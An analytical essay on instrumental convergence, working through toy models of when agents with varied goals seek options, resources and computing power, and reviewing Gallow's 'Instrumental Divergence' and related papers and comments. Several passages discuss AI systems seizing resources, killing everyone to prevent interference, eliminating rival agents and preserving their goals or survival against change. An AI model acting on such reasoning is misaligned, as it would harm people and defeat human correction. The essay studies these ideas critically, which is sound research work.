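The argument from contentment holds only if the traveller is sure that A is good enough. If A has a 90 per cent chance of being good enough and the traveller can't check in advance, a sign at the junction is useful again. It raises the chance of success to 99.9 per cent, so it is worth about a tenth of the value of success to every traveller. An agent with a modest goal may therefore still go to some trouble to improve its chance of success.

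### Giving up what the agent already has

Tarsney notes that most or all choices close off some possibilities that another choice would leave open. On the junction map, the traveller gives up A by going right, and the loss is larger the more it values A. A traveller who values A at 0.5 has an 88 per cent chance of liking at least one of three other prizes better, but the chance falls to 27 per cent if it values A at 0.9.

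Agents often start from a better position than a random one, because they have already made choices. Suppose a traveller has settled at the best of k places and must leave for good to reach any of n new ones. If its values for all the places are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each of the n + k places is equally likely to be the best, so the probability that the traveller gains by leaving is n/(n + k). A traveller that has already chosen among nine places will leave for three more only one time in four. The argument that agents will give up their present position for more options may therefore be much weaker for an agent that has had time to arrange things to its liking than for one that has just begun to act.

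### Long menus

Gallow adds that a larger menu takes more deliberation, so it isn't irrational to want a curated list. We can put rough numbers on this. Suppose a traveller knows what A is worth to it but must inspect every prize beyond the junction before choosing, and each inspection reduces its payoff by 0.01. It expects the best of n prizes to be worth n/(n + 1), so it goes right if its value for A is below n/(n + 1) − 0.01n, which is also the share of travellers who go right. This share is 72 per cent for three prizes, peaks at 81 per cent for nine, and falls to 49 per cent for forty-nine. If travellers could inspect a few prizes and ignore the rest, the share would not fall as prizes were added.

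The table lists these features and whether each raises or lowers the share of travellers who take the road to the junction. The percentages give that share, assuming three prizes beyond the junction and uniformly distributed values unless the entry says otherwise.

| Feature of the situation | Action it favours | Effect on the junction map |
|---|---|---|
| More outcomes beyond the junction | Option-preserving | 75% with three prizes, 90% with nine |
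| Agent is unsure about the world and can learn on the way | Option-preserving | Everyone, if the toll is low enough (gold or silver prizes) |
| Cost of the road | Goal-specific | 50% at c = 0.25 |
| Delay, with nothing gained meanwhile | Goal-specific | 50% at d = 2/3 |
| Risk of the worst outcome | Goal-specific | 50% at a risk of 1/3 |
| Risk of an arbitrary outcome | Goal-specific, but weakly | Above 50% unless a breakdown is certain |
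| Deadline too early to use the options | Goal-specific | 0% of the agents with such a deadline |
| Goal that nearby outcomes are likely to meet fully | Goal-specific, if the road costs anything | 10% if each prize is good enough with probability 0.9 |
| Present position chosen earlier from many | Goal-specific | 25% after a choice among nine |
| Effort needed to inspect each option | Goal-specific when the menu is long | 81% with nine prizes, 49% with forty-nine, at 0.01 each |

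## What makes a resource useful for almost any goal?

Travellers with different goals went to the junction because the roads to three prizes ran through it. Whether a real environment has places like this depends on the layout of its routes. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, have looked for such places systematically.

### Doors

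In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an agent learns skills, such as getting to a particular place, and combines them in longer tasks. To find places worth learning to reach, McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, looked for states that the agent tends to visit on successful attempts at a task but not on unsuccessful ones. Researchers call such states bottlenecks, and the standard example is a doorway between two rooms.

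Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, object that this method compares different paths to the same destination, so it misses any bottleneck that isn't on the way to the current goal. They look for states that matter to journeys between many starting points and many destinations. Their measure is betweenness, which comes from the study of networks. For a state v it is

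Σ (σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ) × wₛₜ, summed over all pairs of other states s and t,

where σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths from s to t, σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through v, and wₛₜ is a weight for how much the journey matters.

Suppose one doorway connects two rooms of ten squares each, and every journey has a weight of 1. There are 20 × 19 = 380 journeys from one square to another, and 200 of them cross between the rooms. Those 200 journeys, and no others, go through the doorway, so its betweenness is 200. An agent with a random starting square and a random destination will use the doorway 53 per cent of the time, and has a reason to use it only when its destination is in the other room.

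If the wall is moved so that one room is a closet with two squares and the other is a hall with eighteen, only 72 journeys, or 19 per cent, cross between them. But an agent in the closet has 18 of its 19 possible destinations beyond the door, while an agent in the hall has only 2. Betweenness averages over starting points, whereas a claim about convergence is usually about an agent in a particular position. Nearly every agent in the closet may therefore head for the door even though its betweenness is low.

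If the two equal rooms have a door at each end of the wall between them, agents no longer depend on either door. They use each one for half of their crossings, or 26 per cent of all journeys. Agents with goals on the far side still have to cross, but an observer can no longer be confident about which door they will use. An agent also has much less reason to guard a door, because closing one of the two only makes some journeys longer, whereas closing the only door put ten squares out of reach.

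A place can be a bottleneck even when no wall blocks the other routes. Şimşek and Barto built a grid without walls, in which actions taken on some squares carried a penalty a hundred times as large as on others. Two places on the grid then had the same role as doorways, because passing through them incurred a smaller total penalty than going any other way. On another map, a single long-range action linked two distant states, and these states had the highest betweenness in their neighbourhoods although an agent could travel without them. A place can therefore attract most agents either because it is the only way through or because it is on the route with the lowest total penalty, but in the second case agents will stop using it if a route with a lower penalty becomes available.

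Şimşek and Barto also tested whether such places are worth learning to reach. On the two-room map and two others, an agent did 100 tasks, each with a randomly chosen goal state. The agent learned much faster with skills for reaching the peaks of betweenness than with basic actions alone. Skills for reaching random places helped in some cases, but much less. The maps were small and each task had just one goal state, but the experiment is direct evidence that knowing how to reach a bottleneck helps with goals that nobody specified in advance.

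### From places to resources

One of these maps shows the possible states of a playroom rather than places. In the playroom, an agent can flip a light switch, ring a bell by hitting it with a ball, and turn on music with a button that works only when the light is on. A toy monkey makes frightened sounds if the bell rings while the music is playing. Betweenness peaks at states from which the agent can change the light, the music or the monkey. Turning on the light is like going through a door, because the agent can't start the music until the light is on.

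Holding fuel or money can be a bottleneck in the same way, if we count what the agent holds as part of the state. Arbital's contributors imagine landing on a distant planet and finding metal pipes and superconducting cables. We might not know what the aliens were making, but we could guess that they needed to move energy. A diamond might contain no iron, so diamonds and paperclips could have nothing in common, but making either would take energy.

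tailcalled (2022), in *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible*, argues that convergence comes from subtasks which many problems share. The essay starts from the no-free-lunch theorems, which say that all algorithms do equally well when we average over every possible task. For example, doing arithmetic correctly gets full marks on a normal test, but it would do very badly on a test that took away a point for every correct sum. Correct arithmetic is useful because we meet many more tests of the normal kind.

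A resource can remain useful when we reverse an agent's goal if the agent can choose how to use it, or not to use it at all, so its usefulness need not be limited to a favoured class of goals. A habit is different, because a program that always gives the right answer will fail a test that rewards wrong answers. An agent that knows arithmetic and how the test is scored can pass both the normal and the reversed test, because it can work out the right answer and write down something else. Similarly, money can help someone who wants to build a dam and someone who wants to prevent it.

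### A world of regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) proves a theorem about this freedom. It models the world as a set of separate regions, each in some state. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region, and each region's next state depends only on its present state and the action chosen for it.

The agent also has a pool of resources, which it can divide among the regions. The resources it allots to a region determine which actions it can take there. An action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones, and unallotted resources stay in the pool. Technology can also be a resource. A furnace, for instance, lets the agent turn ore into steel. Benson-Tilsen and Soares represent space travel by giving the agent's actions no effect in a distant region until it has obtained and spent the resources needed to get there.

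The agent's goal assigns a utility to the final state of each region, and the agent chooses the strategy with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if its utility for that region is the same whatever state the region is in. Since Benson-Tilsen and Soares want to know whether it would leave such a region alone, they define two kinds of "lunch":

- A cheap lunch is a series of actions in a region that returns whatever resources it uses and produces something new at least once.
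- A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources from elsewhere.

If a region the agent is indifferent to contains a free lunch, at least one optimal strategy takes resources from that region. This result is weak because a strategy that leaves the region alone may be just as good. By the main theorem, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region if the region's cheap lunch uses only resources the agent can spare and the proceeds would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them.

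A further theorem extends the conclusion to an agent that cares a little about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere exceeds the largest difference the region's state could make to the agent's utility. The person in Arbital's example who treasures a particular oak tree doesn't meet this condition. She won't cut it down for wood, even if most of the goals she might have had would favour doing so.

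Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, either a 0 or a 1, destroying it to get one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but gives them different weights in different regions.

A small example has two regions of four bits each. The home region contains 0000, and each 1 there is worth 1 to the agent. The other region contains 0110, and the agent is indifferent to it. If the agent uses only the home region, it has to burn two bits to change the other two, for a total of 2. If it burns all four bits in the other region, it can change every bit at home and get 4.

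Now suppose the agent values each 1 in the other region at w. Burning everything there still gives 4. Burning only the two 0s there provides enough energy for three 1s at home, which gives 3 + 2w in total. The agent can also burn bits at home to set all four bits in the other region to 1, which leaves one 1 at home and gives 1 + 4w. So it burns the whole region if w is below 1/2, burns only the two 0s if w is between 1/2 and 1, and sets the whole region to 1s if w is above 1.

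Ties aside, the agent changes the pattern 0110 at every value of w, so someone who cared about that exact pattern would lose it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that people living in a region of a powerful agent's world should not expect the agent to satisfy their preferences by default, even if it cares about the region.

However, their main theorem shows only that the agent takes some resources, which is weaker than their claim that rational agents will tend to "seize all available resources". The stronger result holds in their toy world because every bit is fuel and the agent can almost always use more. Whether the agent would take most of a real region depends on how much it must use up to get each additional unit and what it would do with that unit.

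The model also leaves out most of the drawbacks that made travellers avoid the junction. The agent acts in every region at once, so work in one region never delays work in another. Its utility depends only on the final state, so it loses nothing by spending longer gathering resources. It knows exactly what each action will do. Resources can only add to the available actions, and storing them uses nothing up. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that literal maximisation is intractable in any realistic environment, and that their model doesn't show when an agent with limited abilities would start to behave like this.

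Their definition of a cheap lunch is also stricter than their example of one. The example is solar panels, which take energy to make and return it only later, but the definition requires every single step to return the resources it uses. The theorems therefore don't strictly cover investments that use up resources before returning them, which are the investments where time matters most.

### When investment pays

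Suppose an agent has T steps in which to work, and produces one unit of what it wants at each step. Alternatively, it can spend the first k steps on something that multiplies its rate of work by m, such as a better tool or a faster computer. It will produce T units if it starts at once and m(T − k) if it invests first. Investment pays if

m(T − k) > T, or equivalently T > mk/(m − 1).

If investing takes 10 steps (k = 10) and doubles output per step (m = 2), it increases total output only when the agent has more than 20 steps (T > 20). An agent with 15 steps produces 15 units by starting at once and only 10 by investing first. An agent with 50 steps produces 50 units by starting at once and 80 by investing first.

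As m grows, the threshold falls towards k but never below it, because an agent that uses all its time getting a tool has none left to use it. The threshold is much higher for small improvements. If m is 1.1, T must exceed 110. Risk also raises the threshold. If a doubling has only an even chance of working, it multiplies the rate by 1.5 on average, and T must exceed 30.

The threshold doesn't depend on what the agent is producing, so agents with very different goals may make the same investment. It also applies to an agent that wants to finish a fixed job as soon as possible, if T is the time the job would take without the investment. The bicycle that took five minutes to fetch and doubled the robot's speed was worth fetching for any walk longer than ten minutes.

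If the agent can invest repeatedly, it should apply the same rule to the time it has left. With T = 100, and each doubling taking 10 steps, it should invest eight times and then work for 20 steps, producing 20 × 2⁸ = 5,120 units instead of 100. A ninth doubling would produce the same total. An observer who knew nothing about this agent's goal could therefore predict how it would spend 80 of its 100 steps. If the agent had only 15 steps, it would spend all of them on its particular goal, so the observer could not predict what it would do.

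The assumption that all eight doublings take equally long is generous. If each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, the best plan is to stop after two and start work at step 30. Time horizons and returns on investment therefore matter at least as much to convergence as the variety of goals. Anyone who claims that AI systems will seek computing power whatever their goals needs to say how long the systems expect to work and how quickly the extra computing power would make up for the time spent acquiring it.

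### What a general-purpose resource needs

A general-purpose resource helps with most goals. Tarsney gives a formal counterpart to this idea. For such a resource to attract most agents, it should be usable for many ends, be scarce, last until the agent needs it, be worth more than what the agent gives up to get it, and stay useful as the agent gets more of it. A resource can lack any one of these properties and still have the others.

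Computing power can be used for many different goals, but skill at Go can't. In a comment on tailcalled's essay, Logan Zoellner gave winning at Go and factoring large integers as examples of tasks with no common subgoals. He thought that intelligence is possible because the world is simple, not because tasks share parts. tailcalled replied that we do use different algorithms for the two tasks, but that both need a lot of computing power. A resource's usefulness also depends on the surroundings. Money can be exchanged for more things than any other resource most people own, but a castaway on a desert island can't buy anything with it.

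Air is useful for nearly everything people do, but people on land don't collect it because there is plenty, while divers carry it in tanks because they can't breathe underwater. In the world of bits, the result that the agent burns nearly all of a region it doesn't care about requires enough 0s elsewhere for it to change. If the home region already contained 1111, the agent would have no use for more energy.

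Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss the physicist Frank Tipler's claim that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. They reply that an agent able to use both the energy in space and the sunlight reaching Earth, around 10⁷ joules per square metre of land each day, would leave the sunlight only if taking it used more resources than it provided. This seems right for an agent that always has a use for more energy, but Tipler's conclusion would hold for one that had run out of uses.

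An agent can acquire a storable resource before deciding what to do with it. This is a large part of why an observer can predict the agent's first step without knowing its goal. Wind can't be stored, so although sailors can choose routes and departure dates to catch it, those bound for different ports don't all begin by gathering it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that resources can be stored, since their model lets agents keep unused resources in the pool without using any up.

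Oil that takes more energy to pump than it releases when burned is useless as a source of energy, though someone may still want it to make plastic. A single missing technology can be the reason a resource takes too much energy to obtain. If burning a distant bit gave the agent one unit of energy but reaching it took two, the agent would leave the bit alone until it found a way to get there using less than one unit.

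Thorstad points out that even if agents will pursue some power, it doesn't follow that they will pursue a catastrophic degree of it.

Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of failing at a task, and each extra computer halves the remaining chance of failure. The first computer adds 5 percentage points to its chance of success, the second 2.5, the third 1.25 and the fourth about 0.6. If the delay from acquiring each computer lowers the chance of success by one percentage point, the agent will stop at three, because the gain from a fourth wouldn't make up for the delay. If each delay lowered it by only a hundredth of a point, the agent would stop at nine. But if the agent wanted to produce as much as possible and each computer produced the same amount, it would keep acquiring them as long as each produced more than the agent lost by acquiring it.

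It can be hard to tell from a goal's description whether the goal has a natural stopping point. Arbital's contributors consider an agent that wants to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. They expect it to build fortresses around the button and store energy to repair it, even though the goal sounds modest, because there is always some further threat to guard against. Erik Jenner, in another comment on tailcalled's essay, makes a similar point about an AI system that has to build working nanotechnology. The system needs some resources for experiments and simulations. It might also kill everyone to prevent interference and so raise its chance of success, but people who wanted the nanotechnology don't need that much certainty. Jenner thinks it is worth trying to build systems that do the same tasks with less power.

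### Who keeps the counter clear

John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) argue in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* that an agent's tendency to grab a resource that many goals require depends on whether it pursues its goal for its own sake or as part of something larger. Someone who cares only about baking a chocolate cake won't mind if the oven melts as soon as the cake is done. But if he goes out to buy cocoa powder for that cake, he will take care not to smash the eggs on the way. An instrumental goal has implicit constraints because pursuing it must leave the other parts of the plan achievable.

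Wentworth and Lorell's main example is a restaurant in which every chef cares only about the restaurant's success. Most dishes need clean plates, empty counter space and money. A chef who cared only about one cake might seize as much of these as possible, but a chef who bakes the cake for the sake of the restaurant will keep them available to the others, and will wipe down a counter if he is the best person to do it. He can't know what future customers will order, but he knows that their dishes will probably need counter space. Wentworth and Lorell suggest building an AI system that has only goals constrained in this way, with no higher goal above them. Such a system might avoid obstructing other agents without having to know what they want.

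One reader objected that the chefs cooperate because they already share an end, and predicted that an agent with only instrumental goals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. Wentworth replied that the constraints would allow this only if it didn't interfere with the subgoals of a wide variety of final goals, and that anything the agent did build would be easy for others to use. He called the idea a "hand-wavy mental picture" that still needed a formal definition.

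Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model already contains a constraint like the chef's, since a "cheap lunch" must not use resources that the rest of the agent's strategy needs. But this constraint protects only the agent's own plans, not the people in a region to which the agent is indifferent, so I think the reader's objection is a good one. Everyone's need for counter space explains why a considerate agent would start by protecting the counter, but it doesn't make the agent considerate. Wentworth and Lorell would have to build consideration into the system.

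Another reader suggested that a single powerful agent might keep track of such constraints by setting internal prices for iron ore, robot-hours and so on, and letting each part of its plan buy what it needs. Respecting others' subgoals would then mean respecting a system of virtual property rights. These prices also reflect scarcity, since a resource left over in the best plan has a price of zero.

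A third reader replied that the equivalence between optimal plans and prices holds if agents never prefer less of a good to more, and if one agent's demand doesn't depend on what others have. It can fail for something like a social media platform, which is of little use until many others have joined. How useful such a resource is to an agent depends on the agent's goal, the routes open to that agent, and how many others already use the resource.

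## Why do the choices of agents with random goals often diverge?

Agents with many different goals will seek energy and computing power only if their environment has the right features. In *Instrumental Divergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), Gallow asks how much we could predict from an agent's rationality alone. The acts, outcomes and probabilities can be anything, and only the agent's goal is random. He finds that rationality makes some kinds of act more likely, but often only slightly, and he finds no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources.

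### Conditions on a random goal

Gallow's random goals give every outcome the same average value, μ, and make the values of different outcomes independent. His third condition is symmetry, meaning an outcome's value is as likely to be a given distance above μ as the same distance below it.

He also assumes that there are finitely many outcomes and that their values vary continuously, so exact ties have probability zero. Values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 meet all these conditions, with μ = 1/2. Some outcomes' values can vary more than others'. Several readers doubted that independence is realistic, since similar outcomes usually have similar values, but the results are easiest to understand if we assume it at first.

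### One choice at a time

Suppose an agent makes only one choice. Gallow's Proposition 1 is that if two acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many goals favour each act over the other. To prove it, Gallow picks a set of outcomes that is more probable under act A than under act B. Infinitely many goals give one value to every outcome in the set and a lower value to every other outcome, and all of these goals favour A. Swapping A and B gives the same result for B.

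But some acts aren't strictly best for any goal. Gallow describes a menu that has, for each outcome, an act certain to bring it about, plus one uncertain act that might bring about any of them. The uncertain act's expected utility is an average of the outcomes' values, so it can't exceed the highest of them, and no goal makes this act strictly better than all the others.

The agent on this menu cares only about which outcome it gets. If it can also care about how it got there, the uncertain act has outcomes of its own, and an agent that prefers not to know the future may choose it. Gallow calls a decision "grand world" if no outcome can follow from more than one act. Proposition 2 is that for any act in such a decision, infinitely many goals make that act the single best one. The proof gives every outcome of that act one value and all other outcomes a lower value. Gallow thinks real decisions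 are grand world because agents can care about what they do as well as what results, like his agent that would rather keep calculating π.

By Proposition 3, the main result about pairs of acts, a randomly sampled goal is exactly as likely to favour A over B as B over A. This holds whether or not the two acts share outcomes, and whatever their risks.

Gallow's proof uses characteristic functions, a standard way of describing probability distributions, but we can see the idea by reversing a goal. We replace each value v with 2μ − v, where μ is the average, so that an outcome 0.2 above the average becomes 0.2 below it. Because the values are independent and symmetrically distributed around μ, the reversed goal is exactly as likely as the original. Reversing the goal also reverses the order of any two acts.

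For example, the agent in the earlier calculation valued outcomes A, B and C at 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2, so it preferred A for certain to a gamble worth 0.62. If μ is 1/2, the reversed values are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.8. The gamble is then worth 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38, which beats the 0.3 from A. Reversing any goal that favours the certain outcome gives a goal that favours the gamble.

Turner and colleagues also paired goals, but by moving values from one outcome to another. Their method shows that a larger set of outcomes has an advantage over a smaller one, while pairing each goal with its reverse shows that neither of two particular acts has an advantage over the other.

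By Proposition 3, the uncertain act is better than each certain act for half of all goals. But for any goal, at least one certain act does at least as well, so the uncertain act is never the single best on the menu. We therefore can't work out the likely choice from a longer menu by comparing acts in pairs.

Proposition 5 instead shows that in a decision with n acts, each with its own outcomes, every act has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, or 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four. An act has a 1/2 chance of beating any one rival in expected utility. If it has already beaten some of them, its expected utility is probably high, so its chance of beating the next is at least 1/2. Multiplying the chances for all n − 1 rivals gives the minimum.

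With ten acts on the menu, this minimum is one in 512. With thirty, it is about one in 537 million, whereas thirty equally likely acts would each have a one in thirty chance. For long menus, the proposition therefore guarantees very little about any particular act.

Proposition 3 also implies that in a one-off decision, no act has more than a 1/2 chance of being the best choice for an agent with random goals. The best act must beat every rival, and an act beats any one rival at most half the time.

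### Acts that leave less to chance

Chances can still differ between acts when there are three or more of them. To say which acts have an advantage, Gallow adds the assumption that the values of all outcomes are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. He then measures how much an act leaves to chance by treating its probabilities as the coordinates of a point and taking the distance from that point to the origin:

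‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²), summed over all outcomes W.

If A leads to one outcome for certain, this magnitude is 1. If A is a coin toss between two outcomes, it is √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71, and if A leads to four outcomes with equal probability, it is 0.5. A lower magnitude means that A's outcome is less certain.

The magnitude matters because averaging many independent values brings an act's expected utility closer to μ, just as the average of a hundred dice rolls is usually closer to 3.5 than a single roll is. If σ is the standard deviation of each outcome's value, the standard deviation of the act's expected utility is σ‖P_A‖. An act whose outcome is certain is therefore more likely to be either very good or very bad for the agent than an act that spreads its probability over many outcomes.

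An act is chosen from three or more only if it does better than all the others, which usually takes a high value. Having a very low value rather than a middling one hardly reduces its chance of being chosen, because an act that comes second isn't chosen either. Proposition 4 is that an act's chance of being chosen rises with its magnitude. Gallow illustrates this with three acts that leave different amounts to chance. The act that leaves least to chance has about a 38 per cent chance of being chosen, and the others have about 33 and 29 per cent.

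Suppose one act has a certain outcome and two others are coin tosses, each between two outcomes of its own. The certain act is then best for 36.6 per cent of goals and each coin toss for 31.7 per cent. If we instead spread each uncertain act over a huge number of outcomes, its expected utility will be close to μ for nearly every goal. The certain act will then be best for close to half of goals, and each uncertain act for close to a quarter. Half and a quarter are the upper and lower limits for three acts, so even extreme differences in uncertainty can make one act at most twice as likely to be best as another.

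With only two acts there is no such advantage, since Proposition 3 fixes each act's probability of being chosen at one half. The printed proof of Proposition 4 is wrong here because it assumes that a higher magnitude always improves an act's chances. That is true only when the act's expected utility is above the mean. Below the mean, a higher magnitude lowers the expected utility further. With one other act the gains and losses cancel exactly, but with two or more the gains are larger, so the proposition holds for menus of three or more acts.

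Gallow does not think this tendency favours the means on Bostrom's list. An agent that improves its own mind may not know what it will choose afterwards, so self-improvement may leave more to chance than doing nothing. If the agent is new and disruptive, protecting its life may also leave more to chance than ending it.

A reader of Gallow's 2023 draft suggested that such an agent would want to eliminate other agents, since the world would be more predictable without them. Gallow replied that the attempt might still leave a great deal to chance, because each stage could depend on how people responded. The magnitude measures uncertainty about everything that may follow from an act, including its failure, and not just how predictable the world will be if it succeeds.

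### Plans and later choices

Most arguments for convergence are about what an agent does now to be better placed later. Looking only at one-off decisions misses this, so Gallow extends his results to sequences of choices by considering contingency plans, which specify what the agent will do at every later choice it may face.

Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should treat such plans. A resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start and sticks to it, even if a different act later looks better. A sophisticated agent works backwards. It predicts what it will want to do at the last stage, takes that as fixed, and then decides what to do earlier.

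Gallow illustrates the difference with an agent that wants only paperclips and always picks the act it would be gladdest to learn it had picked. Yesterday, a predictor that is never wrong forecast whether the agent would hand over one paperclip at the second stage of a game, and gave it 100 paperclips if the forecast was yes. At the first stage, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the forecast.

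If the agent doesn't know the forecast, it will hand over the one paperclip, because doing so is evidence that it will get the 100. If it knows the forecast, handing over the paperclip only loses it one. A resolute agent refuses to pay the 90, learns the forecast, still hands over one paperclip, and ends with 99. A sophisticated agent expects that if it learned the forecast, it would keep the paperclip and end with nothing. So it pays 90 to avoid learning the forecast, hands over one more, and ends with 9.

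An agent that can bind itself in advance, as Ulysses did by having his crew tie him to the mast, will behave like a resolute agent. Such agents choose once among plans for the whole sequence, so Gallow's results about acts apply to plans. If two plans differ in their expected consequences, random goals are equally likely to favour either.

In Gallow's game "Take or Wait?", a player is offered a new prize each day and can take it or wait. With ten prizes there are ten plans, one for each day on which the player might stop. If the values of the prizes are independent and identically distributed, each plan is best for one player in ten. Only one plan takes the first prize, so nine players in ten wait on day one.

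A sophisticated player compares the first prize with the best of the other nine, so it also waits nine times out of ten. Gallow concludes that, other things equal, both kinds of agent are more likely to make choices that leave them more choices later. He warns that the tendency may not be equally strong in both.

### Does a rational agent keep its goals?

The same reasoning supports one item on Bostrom's list. Gallow imagines an agent that will choose between a and b. Before choosing, it can keep its present goal or switch to one that would lead it to choose a.

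If the agent cares only about whether it gets a or b, keeping its goal is never worse than switching. Half of all agents prefer a and lose nothing by switching, while the other half prefer b and would get a instead. If the agent may also care about whether its goal changes, it can reach three outcomes: keeping the goal and choosing a, keeping it and choosing b, and switching and getting a. Switching is best only if the agent values the third outcome most. If the three values are independent and identically distributed, one agent in three switches and the other two keep their goals.

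The advantage of keeping the current goal is larger when the agent has more options. With ten options instead of two, and a new goal that would lead the agent to one of them, 10 agents in 11 keep their goals. With two options, if the agent doesn't know which one the new goal would favour, about 71 per cent keep their goals when values are uniform. In each case, keeping the goal is like taking the road to the junction, because the agent can still choose among the outcomes using its current values.

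Some situations reverse this. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing it changes the agent's goal to pressing the right one. Pressing the right button changes the goal back. If the agent protected its original goal from change, it could never press the left button.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, object that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Arguments for convergence rely only on means-rationality. An agent that abandons a goal will probably not achieve it, but by the time it fails, it no longer has that goal. So, they argue, it never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time.

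The standard counterexample is Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it, and the wall is never finished. Critics of the paper say that she makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one unless she presses the button. Southan and his co-authors reply that the usual rule against giving up the means to one's goal has an exception when the means is having the goal.

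The critics seem to be right about agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent evaluates the whole future by the values it has when it chooses. If it values a finished wall more than an unfinished one, pressing the button has higher expected utility, all else being equal. One participant in the discussion contrasted this with an agent that judges each future moment by whatever goal it will have at that moment. That agent would have a reason to give itself very easy goals, which isn't how we normally think of someone who wants something.

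Southan answers that his argument is not about agents of this second kind, and is not a prediction of what any agent will do. He says that keeping a goal is usually useful and rational, and denies only that giving it up is irrational. If so, the figure of two in three still holds for the agents in Gallow's model, who by assumption evaluate their options with their present goals. The objection instead casts doubt on whether every agent with a goal must evaluate its options that way. Southan accepts that an AI system might keep its goals for other reasons, but notes that arguing from those reasons would require more assumptions about the system.

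### More choices, less survival

Gallow argues that an agent can want to keep its goals without wanting to survive. His agents' goals concern the whole history of the world, including what happens after they die, so an agent can want something that doesn't require its presence. If it dies, it no longer has its goal, but nobody has changed the goal.

Gallow rejects the second with the example of a game of Russian roulette. The agent can take a safe option, which ends the game with the agent alive, or pull the trigger, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Gallow supposes that a resolute agent is equally likely to adopt any plan. Every plan but one begins by pulling the trigger, so the agent will probably pull it.

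The assumption that all plans are equally likely overstates the effect somewhat, because plans that begin by pulling the trigger share a possible outcome, death on the first pull, and the longer ones depend more on chance. If every ending, including each possible death, has a value drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, then 50 per cent of agents pull the trigger when the game allows one pull, 63 per cent when it allows two, and 68 per cent when it allows three. If all plans were equally likely, the shares would be 50, 67 and 75 per cent.

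Gallow also expects sophisticated agents, which work backwards from the last choice, to take the safe option more often than resolute agents, which compare whole plans. But in this game the two methods give the same answer, as long as the agent doesn't care which plan it was following when it died.

Many agents pull the trigger even when all of them give death a value of 0, the lowest possible. The share is 42 per cent when they can pull it only once and 54 per cent when they can pull it up to three times. This happens because the model treats stopping safely after one pull and stopping safely after two as different outcomes with unrelated values, so an agent may prefer one of the later endings. Most people would regard them as the same outcome and would have no reason to play.

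Gallow draws the narrower lesson that an act may give an agent more possible choices without making it more likely to survive to make them. Whether random goals favour survival depends on the decision. In the shutdown problem from the previous sections, the agent could reach most outcomes only by staying on, whereas in roulette it must risk death to reach most of them.

### Comparing plans and comparing first steps

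A reader of the draft asked whether nearly every goal except suicide would benefit from self-preservation. Gallow answered with Proposition 3. He said that if we don't know what an agent wants, we should think it as likely to prefer any given plan that involves self-preservation as any given plan that doesn't.

Another commenter replied that this answers the wrong question. Suppose one plan makes a million small changes to the world, and another first improves the agent's technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. Random goals may well be equally likely to favour either plan. But the argument for convergence is that most of the *best* plans begin by improving technology, which can be true even if random goals are equally likely to favour either of any two plans. The commenter suggested asking instead whether an agent is more likely than chance to choose a particular first action from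 those available.

"Take or Wait?" shows that the commenter is right about the logic. In the ten-day game, all ten plans are equally likely, and nine of them begin by waiting. Gallow's maximum of a half applies to each plan, but many plans can share a first step, and the chance of that step is the sum of the chances of those plans. In the discussion, Gallow stressed that the tendencies he had found were small. That is fair for one choice from a long menu, but at the start of the ten-day game there are only two acts, and waiting has a 90 per cent chance.

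As a more realistic example, the commenter described a world whose state is a list of a thousand numbers and which lasts a million time steps. Ordinary actions make small edits to the numbers. Other actions represent gaining intelligence, technology or resources, and give the agent more control later. The agent's goal is a random function over the world's entire history. The commenter thought it clear that most agents in this world would start by gaining control.

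Gallow was not confident either way, because he saw two opposing effects. If an early action allows more choices later, more plans begin with it, which makes it more likely to be chosen. But those plans may also be less predictable, which makes it less likely. He had no idea which effect would be larger in the commenter's world.

Suppose that on the junction map, values are independent and normally distributed, and each prize beyond the junction becomes a coin toss between two outcomes of its own, while A remains certain. The share of agents who choose the junction falls from 75 per cent to 70. If each prize becomes a lottery over four equally likely outcomes, the share falls to 65 per cent. It never falls below half, however uncertain the lotteries are, because half of agents would prefer even a single lottery to A. Extra uncertainty can therefore weaken the advantage of having more plans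 over a first step that leads to a single plan, but can't reverse it. If both roads led to three plans, and those on one road were less predictable, most agents would take the other.

The commenter then removed both tendencies from the example. In this version, every action has a known result, and better technology lets the agent change a number by 0.1 at a time instead of 0.01, without changing how many actions are available. He maintained that most agents would still improve their technology first, though this depended a little on the distribution of goals.

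It depends heavily on the distribution, as a smaller version shows. Suppose the world is a single number that starts at 0, and the agent has nine moves. An edit raises or lowers the number by 1. On the first move only, the agent can instead improve its technology, so that each of its eight remaining edits changes the number by 10. An agent that starts editing immediately can end on any of the ten odd numbers from −9 to 9, while one that improves first can end on only nine numbers, −80, −60, −40 and so on up to 80.

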